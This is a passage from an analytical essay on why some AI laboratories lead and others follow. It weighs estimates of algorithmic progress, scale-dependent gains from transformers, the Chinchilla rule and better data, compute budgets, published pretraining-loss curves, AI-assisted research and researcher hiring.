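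Scher (2025) tried to measure catching up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, he identified the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it, then fitted a line to their compute over time. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the typical line, and nearly 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to scores with more data.

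As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the method was unreliable. He thought wasteful models such as Grok 3 had produced the high figures, because a trend line that starts with a wasteful model falls steeply as soon as a normal one appears. At one score, the estimate was 30,000-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached that score with far less compute about a week after Grok 3, which was too soon for new inventions to explain the difference. But when Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the typical figure stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold. Shah then withdrew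 that part of his criticism.

Shah's other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune models to popular benchmarks, and reasoning models save on training partly by using more compute for each answer. Even so, Shah and Scher disagreed less than it first appeared. When asked to forecast how much less compute a model would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release, Scher gave a central estimate of a 20-fold reduction and Shah gave about 13-fold. Both are much faster than Ho's threefold a year, which covered only pretraining.

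A simple calculation connects these rates to the lags on benchmarks. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and always has access to equally good methods. It reaches the leader's present level when better methods and new hardware have together made up the tenfold difference in compute.

| Annual gain from methods | Lag if the follower's compute stays the same | Lag if it grows fivefold a year |
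|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, and Kai-Fu Lee puts Chinese companies' training budgets at less than a tenth of their American rivals'. A shortage of compute alone would therefore produce a lag of about that length, even if Chinese laboratories learned every new method immediately. This calculation probably makes Chinese laboratories look better than they are, because the faster catch-up rates include gains from distillation.

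To take the lead with a tenth of the compute, the follower would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's current ones. The 41-fold spread among models from the same company suggests that an advantage of that size could occasionally occur. The advantage would last only until the leader trained a new model with the same methods.

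## Controlled experiments: which improvements depend on scale

Experiments avoid the main weakness of the statistical studies, because researchers can set the compute themselves and change one method at a time. Researchers at MIT did this and found that two changes account for most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. Both changes help more as training runs grow. In a second experiment, improvements in data since 2019 helped more than improvements in model design. Both experiments used at most a millionth of the compute used to train a frontier model, so what they imply about frontier models depends heavily on how far the results can be extrapolated.

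### Ablations and scaling experiments

In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a model, retrain it from scratch and measure how much the loss rises. They can convert that rise into a compute-equivalent gain by comparing how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss.

A single ablation measures the gain at only one size of training run. In a scaling experiment, researchers train models with the older and newer methods at several sizes and plot loss against compute on logarithmic scales, where each method traces a nearly straight line. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every size. If the newer method's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

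The compute-equivalent gain is therefore a function of compute, f(C), which satisfies

loss of the new method with C / f(C) operations = loss of the old method with C operations

If f(10²⁰) is 3 and f(10²⁴) is 30, the same method is three times as efficient at the smaller scale and thirty times as efficient at the larger one. Most statistical estimates leave out this dependence on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for instance, assumes that the gain is the same at every scale because there was too little data to test that assumption.

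### Small gains from single changes

The definition comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT published in November 2025 and have since revised. They ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/50,000 the size of GPT-3.

Each change to the transformer gave less than a twofold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A newer way of marking the order of words (rotary encoding) gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

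The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch to the transformer, predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the older network the researchers compared it with, but the measured figure was 7.9. Nearly all of the shortfall came from four changes made since 2017, which had a predicted combined gain of 3.55-fold but a measured gain of 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, similarly, a Model T engine might run worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part has improved.

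The size of the overlap is uncertain. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted lines, the four changes gave a 2.7-fold improvement, much closer to the prediction.

### The transformer's growing advantage

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the main kind of recurrent network before 2017. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight chips. They fitted these curves, in which C is training compute:

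LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two curves equal gives f(C) proportional to C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the extrapolated advantage is about 77-fold.

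A transformer without the four later changes had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those changes seem to help about equally across the range of scales tested.

An earlier experiment found a similar but less certain contrast. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes and measured the gain from several changes. A gain below 1 means the change wasted compute.

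| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers in the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to run attention on a chip | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares keys and values to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

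The last two changes hurt the smaller model but did almost no harm in the larger one, as expected if their benefits depend on scale. But neither had become useful by 110 million parameters. The first three, which Sanderson and colleagues class as independent of compute, lost much of their value when the model doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether that decline continues. The researchers also stopped training after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run takes about 600,000.

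Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, using results from the original 2017 paper. Their estimate is lower than the MIT figure, even though they compared single transformers with systems that combined several models, which makes the gain look larger.

### The Chinchilla rule

The second scale-dependent change was a rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Under the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, a developer with a hundred times the compute would build a model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow equally, so the same developer should make both ten times as large. In practice, DeepMind's rule works out to about 20 tokens of text for each parameter.

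DeepMind tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla, which gave the rule its name. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute, because it was trained on four times as much text (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

The old rule was nearly right for small models but became less efficient with scale. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the gain from switching is about 1.2-fold for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.4-fold for 10²² and 18-fold for 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers had followed the old rule exactly, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know who did. OpenAI itself did not follow it for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters when the rule would have recommended about 500 billion for that much compute. The real saving was therefore probably smaller than the formula implies.

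### Two changes, 88% of the gain

The researchers then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and added up the gains over an LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

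The total is within a factor of seven of Ho's 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, which the total leaves out, might account for some of the difference. At 10¹⁶ operations the gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance, would bring over a decade.

The true share of scale-dependent changes could be even higher. "Everything else" includes a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that instead found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute.

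Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model each year but changes nothing else. Its methods seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the gain that statistical studies credit to methods may come from applying a few old inventions to more compute, in which case those studies understate compute's share.

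### Better data

The MIT experiments kept the training text the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the text and the recipe for building the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing loss would have favored models whose training data resembled the test text.

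Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a better dataset helped whichever model was trained on it.

This is compatible with the MIT result, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. In both experiments, changes made to the model since the transformer helped only modestly at small scale. The results differ more on data, where Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier studies of at most a threefold gain.

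The improvement seems to come from better text. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. That was large enough, since a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion by the Chinchilla rule. The builders of the 2025 collection started with far more of the web and trained a program to pick out text that improves a model's performance. If they judged performance by tests like the ones Patel and Han used, the 12-fold figure partly reflects that choice of tests.

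Patel and Han argue that model design contributed mainly by making large training runs possible. Long runs on many chips tend to break down when numbers grow out of control or memory runs out, and much design work has gone into preventing this. Small experiments cannot measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps large models less, because these models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too and need far more text. If so, the gain from filtering might shrink as compute grows, whereas the transformer's gain increases.

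### Who gains most

A published invention can widen the gap between two laboratories that adopt it on the same day. Suppose both use LSTMs and one has ten times the other's compute. If both switch to transformers, each gets a model as good as an LSTM trained with much more compute. On the MIT curves, an LSTM would need 24 times as much compute to match the richer laboratory's transformer as to match the poorer one's, up from ten times before the switch. This supports the importance of compute but also gives inventions a large role, because the extra compute would have helped much less without the transformer.

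Large laboratories may also find such inventions more easily. A researcher with a few chips could try sparse attention, see it fail and give up on it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that leading laboratories avoid this mistake by running medium-sized trials on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, a small number for them but more than most outsiders can afford. Small tests can also make ideas look too promising. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

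The transformer is a partial counterexample. On the MIT curves, it was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest runs, and its inventors trained the final model on eight chips. Discovering it took only modest hardware, but the size of its efficiency advantage depended on scale.

The results on data suggest another source of advantage, because a laboratory can publish a model and still keep its data work private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, which takes only a few pages to describe. The download does not include the training text, the programs that filtered it, or the failed attempts that showed what to filter. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, although this includes practice tasks for reasoning training. If better data is worth a 12-fold gain at the frontier too, a company could keep a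 substantial lead without any secret architecture. Patel and Han's doubts about large models are a reason to expect a smaller gain.

### How far tiny experiments can be trusted

The MIT team's largest runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, but its conclusions about 2023 concern runs about 100,000 times larger. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in a slope into a large error in the estimated gain. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, though the two main changes still made up most of it. The same risk affected OpenAI's rule for model size, which was wrong partly because OpenAI had derived it from models that were too small. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² operations, so there is no direct check on the 352-fold figure.

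The result also depends on the older network the team chose, a plain single-layer LSTM. It beat a two-layer version at every size they tried, but they did not test later variants. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well and have published little about large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and longer ones might have increased the transformer's advantage.

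The controlled experiments leave out reasoning training, which produced the largest recent jump in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, although o3 scored about 20 points higher on capability. An experiment that measures pretraining loss would have missed that gain. Reasoning training is probably scale-dependent too, since DeepSeek's attempts with small models failed, but Forethought notes that no one has measured how its gain changes with compute. Reasoning training comes at the end of a long process, so a clean experiment would have to control for every earlier step.

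The experiments also cover only published methods, and private ones may be much better. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the coding-model start-up Magic, reports that a model trained with the company's own recipe matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on unseen code and research papers with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's runs were about a million times larger than those at MIT. Magic attributes the result to tens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, whose gains multiplied together. That sounds more like steady engineering than a rare breakthrough, but Magic has not published the gain from each change, so one or two of them could account for most of the total.

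### Davidson's argument about yearly measurements

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without more chips. He accepts that if most progress depends on scale, it would slow when compute stops growing, but he thinks the effect is probably small. His answer depends on how companies measure progress.

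In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. Some of that gain exists only because compute tripled. To exclude it, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on the old budget of 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute only tripled. The MIT study compares modern methods with an LSTM across a far larger range of compute, so scale dependence has a much larger effect on its total.

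Davidson is guessing at how companies make these calculations, and his argument is about one company's progress from year to year. Leaders and followers can differ in compute by more than a factor of three. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer, three times the compute increases the gain by about a third, ten times nearly doubles it, and a thousand times multiplies it by seven. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore get about half the benefit from an invention like the transformer. The rate will differ for other inventions, and the companies that have measured it at full scale have not published their results, though Davidson has asked them to.

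## Company records: compute budgets and training loss

AI companies hold the most useful measurements of what produces a lead, and a few of these became public in 2026. Anthropic paid more than ten times as much for compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese rivals combined, according to spending data. OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models in November and December 2026. The figures suggest that leading takes a lot of compute, mostly for research, but that the size of the final training run matters less than outsiders assumed.

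### Where the compute goes

The two Chinese companies in Epoch AI's spending comparison are MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. OpenAI's advantage over them is even larger. Most laboratories spend more on experiments than on the final training runs for their released models. They compare designs in small models, repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, and drop many along the way.

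Followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though other companies have already found out what works. Presumably they have to adjust the settings of each method for their own data and chips, and rediscover whatever the originator kept secret.

A company can also have far more compute than its rivals without using it on one enormous training run. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind its models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

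Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says methods have improved so fast that a model's training compute has become a poor guide to its capability. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

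Anthropic has an interest in this point. Since June 2026 it has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold at which safety rules apply to large developers, and its figures help show that the current threshold misses strong models. It also gave only an upper limit, which may exclude compute used to generate training data. Still, Anthropic has let outside evaluators see its training data and compute records, so a false statement about most of a year's models would be risky.

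The disclosure makes the statistical studies harder to interpret, because they measure only the compute used in the final run. If Anthropic finds a better training recipe by running thousands of experiments, the gain shows up in a regression as an effect of methods, although finding the recipe took compute. The studies could then understate how much compute contributes to a lead, even while they overstate the importance of large training runs.

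### Testing the tenfold-gap argument

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that neither inventing nor copying can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, partly because richer laboratories can do both too. According to the essay, poorer laboratories do have one advantage in invention. A failed training run costs them less, so they can risk trying unproven designs, while a company planning a run many times larger will prefer a design it trusts. But testing a design on a small model often doesn't show whether it will work in a large one, and finding out takes compute.

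The record since 2023 mostly supports this, since DeepSeek's inventions never put it ahead of the American companies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fits less well, because it scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with an estimated hundredth of the training compute, and Epoch AI considers even a tenfold gap too large to close. However, Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and a company that wastes compute is much easier to beat than one that has ten times as much as its rival and uses it well. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anthropic's typical 2026 models took at most 17 times as many and remained ahead.

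The tenfold figure is based on MiniMax and Zhipu, start-ups whose spending is a poor guide to that of Alibaba or ByteDance, which own large data centres. Epoch AI lacks data on most companies' total budgets, so it used the compute of individual models to judge how the gap had changed. It guesses that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same, and that this is why the gap in capability has too. That is plausible, but the capability gap would also have stayed the same if Chinese laboratories had waited each time for American ones to show what worked.

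### Turning a compute gap into months

The earlier calculation of the lag from a tenfold gap also works for other gaps, and for followers that make up part of the difference by copying. The results are only an illustration, because the growth rates vary from year to year and between estimates. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each operation three times as useful. The leader's effective compute, which combines the two, then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute, the same methods and the same growth will reach the leader's present level after

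lag = 12 months × log(10) / log(4 × 3) ≈ 11 months

If copying narrows the gap by a factor of three, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the follower lags by about 6 months. The reduction has to come from something the leader can't use, such as avoiding the leader's failed experiments or training on answers from the leader's models.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag with no recovery | Lag if the follower recovers a factor of three |
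|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 months | None |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 30-fold | 16 months | 11 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 17 months |

Under the same growth rates, the seven-month average lag of Chinese models corresponds to a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute, and Kimi K3's lag of about five months corresponds to a 2.8-fold gap. If Chinese laboratories really had a tenth of the compute, they made up a factor of two to four in other ways.

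These numbers assume that the ratio between the two companies' compute stays constant and that capability depends only on effective compute. An invention like the transformer breaks the second assumption because it benefits the larger laboratory disproportionately. The threefold gain from methods is also uncertain. Patel and Han's small-scale results imply a gain of only about 1.9-fold a year, which would lengthen the lag from 11 months to 14, while the higher estimates that include post-training would shorten it.

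### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, came close to buying its way to the frontier with compute. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said in October 2024 that xAI had built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 of them in 122 days. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and in July its Grok 4 came within one point of the ECI record. The company had money and experienced staff but no famous invention of its own, and the important methods were already in use elsewhere.

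By August 2026 xAI's best model had fallen more than six points behind the frontier and below Kimi K3, even though the company had kept adding chips. xAI may have used its compute to approach the frontier quickly without building a research programme that could keep up once the frontier moved faster.

Meta's history fits less well with the view that compute decides which company leads. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 was about one point below the ECI record. Its next generation, Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, for a closed model. Meta's capital spending came to about $72 billion in 2025, so it was not short of money, though much of its hardware serves advertising and social media. The company hired leading researchers from its rivals and started again.

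Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and claimed state-of-the-art results on tasks where a model operates software. Artificial Analysis scored the standard version at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The more capable Muse Wonder Full may score higher. Even so, Meta had spent two years falling behind and had not caught up, despite having one of the largest supplies of chips in the world.

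Two companies are a small sample, and the public knows little about how either divides its chips between research, training and customers. But neither company's history fits a simple rule that whoever has the most hardware leads. Compute brought xAI near the frontier quickly, and it let Meta try again after a failure that would have finished a smaller company.

### What the loss records measure

Meta's and xAI's difficulties raise the question of how well the leading companies use their compute, and pretraining loss is the measure their own researchers watch. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how it is calculated. The developer gives a model text it has not seen, records the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next, and averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and one of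 10% gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Perplexity expresses the same result differently:

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, equivalent to giving the right token a 40% chance each time. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, equivalent to a 47% chance.

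Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to use loss as a common measure when they agree on limits for AI development. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table lists some of the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (AECI), as 机器之心 reports them.

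| Company | Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
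| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that each company uses its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models predict better.

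Training loss is in one way better evidence than benchmarks, because customers never see it and a company has little commercial reason to tune its models to it. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower in capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored more than ten points higher.

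In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability progress is not reflected in training loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the recent progress in open models therefore came from something other than lower base-model perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

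### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They plotted the released models' losses by date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast, with a range of about four to ten. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, so a sudden speed-up needs an explanation.

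The simplest explanation for the bend in the curve is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up with its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all its progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend.

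gw combines this with larger training runs. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so by 2026 it had a stock of untried methods and more chips than it had used in any previous run. Five or six months passed between Spud and the model that became GPT-6.2 Astra. A very large run takes three or four, which leaves time for OpenAI to have increased the scale again, perhaps in overlapping steps. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations have to do better.

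OpenAI has not published the compute used to train each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fall in loss came from larger training runs or better methods. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. The new models should lie on an extension of the old curve if larger runs explain the fall, and below it if better methods do.

Some of the acceleration may be measurement error. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and the later models' losses look too high compared with those of earlier models. That would hide some of the progress before 2025 and exaggerate the contrast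 with 2026, but it cannot explain the 2026 fall unless the tokenizer changed again. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so newer models may also have trained on similar code.

Anthropic's curve is a partial check because it uses different text. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, with a loss of 0.250, in February 2026, and the November model has reached 0.225. The recent rate is about 0.035 a year, roughly twice the earlier one. Finding a faster fall at a second company makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact. The comparison is loose, though, because the recent models belong to a larger class than the Sonnets.

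The difference between twofold and sevenfold also supports gw's explanation. Anthropic had achieved about 70% of its total reduction in loss since Claude 1 by the time of Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI achieved most of its reduction after GPT-5.2. A company that released no improvements for years and then released those it had accumulated would produce this kind of sharp bend.

Capability benchmarks show no matching sevenfold acceleration. METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still a hypothesis, but it could explain why OpenAI's loss departs from its old trend while its capability scores do not. OpenAI may in any case have been catching up in one part of development after doing very well in another.

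### AI systems as research staff

The acceleration may also come from the models themselves, which now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that make them. This could matter much more for who leads, because a small lead could grow if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

With access to internal records at Anthropic, METR estimated that capability had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI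 as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

How much of this comes from AI labour is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit when it attributed 80% of the acceleration to it. Research also needs chips to test ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

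progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed. If research compute also doubles, it takes only twice the labour, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Allowing for the growth in research compute that a company would want, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below half.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's progress on the ECI may have sped up later than OpenAI's because Anthropic scaled up reasoning training later. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed constant. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If AI labour were the main cause, the frontier might have sped up twice, but each company sped up once.

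This would mean that Anthropic rose to first place as a fast follower, by scaling up a method that the company it overtook had originated. But reasoning training cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, and pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

AI labour would probably favour companies with more compute. In Tadepalli's model, a follower with a tenth of the research compute and equally good staff would progress at 35% of the leader's rate. A company with less compute can still have equally good human researchers, but AI researchers run on chips. If they did all the work, a company with a tenth of the chips might also have a tenth of the labour, and its rate would fall to 10% of the leader's. Epoch AI argues less formally, and also expects AI assistance to widen the gap even if relative compute stays the same.

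Followers can pay to use Claude or GPT for research, but they cannot buy access to the newest internal models. In November, Anthropic's newest internal model was 6.9 AECI points ahead of Fable 5.2, more than the company had gained between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. The leader therefore has an assistant a few months ahead of the one its rivals can pay to use, and can run many more copies of it.

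### Private methods and how level the two companies are

Anthropic treats its unpublished advances as valuable to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was cutting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing training losses shows competitors where OpenAI stands, although the losses alone do not show how to achieve them.

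A company could lengthen its lead by keeping its methods private. In the earlier illustration, suppose the leader had ten times the compute and also kept a year's worth of better methods to itself. The threefold gain would turn the tenfold gap into a thirtyfold one, and the lag would grow from 11 months to 16. Few secrets are likely to last that long. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if companies agreed to hold back from training better models but kept improving their methods, the unused improvements could leak or rivals could steal them. Methods that a company uses but does not publish carry the same risk.

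OpenAI and Anthropic seem close to level. GPT-6.2 Astra scores three points below Claude Fable 5.2 on AECI, a smaller gap than Anthropic gained in the two months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The real gap may be even smaller, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, according to 机器之心. Both companies have stronger unreleased models with clearly lower losses, and Anthropic does not know how OpenAI's would score.

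OpenAI's curve was nearly flat for three years while the company led in reasoning, and Anthropic's fell more steadily. By late 2026 both were falling quickly, and the companies' public models were within a few months of each other. Secrecy could have kept one company well ahead only if its rival had neither the secret nor anything as good. Either the two companies have been finding equally useful methods separately, or some of what each discovers reaches the other.

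## Personnel data: how researchers carry methods between laboratories

Researchers who change employers could carry discoveries between OpenAI and Anthropic. Such moves are common, and Anthropic has gained more from them than its rivals have. But hiring does not fully explain which laboratories reach the frontier. Meta recruited heavily from other laboratories in 2025 and was still well behind more than a year later, while DeepSeek came close to the frontier with a staff trained mostly in China.

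### Why a published method still needs skilled people

A paper leaves out much of what its authors learned, such as which settings made training unstable and which promising ideas failed. In DeepSeek's tests, for example, PPO nearly matched GRPO only after careful tuning, and a recruit who had tuned PPO elsewhere would have known what to change. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers also have a sense of which ideas are worth trying, know how to run very large experiments, and make it easier to recruit other scientists.

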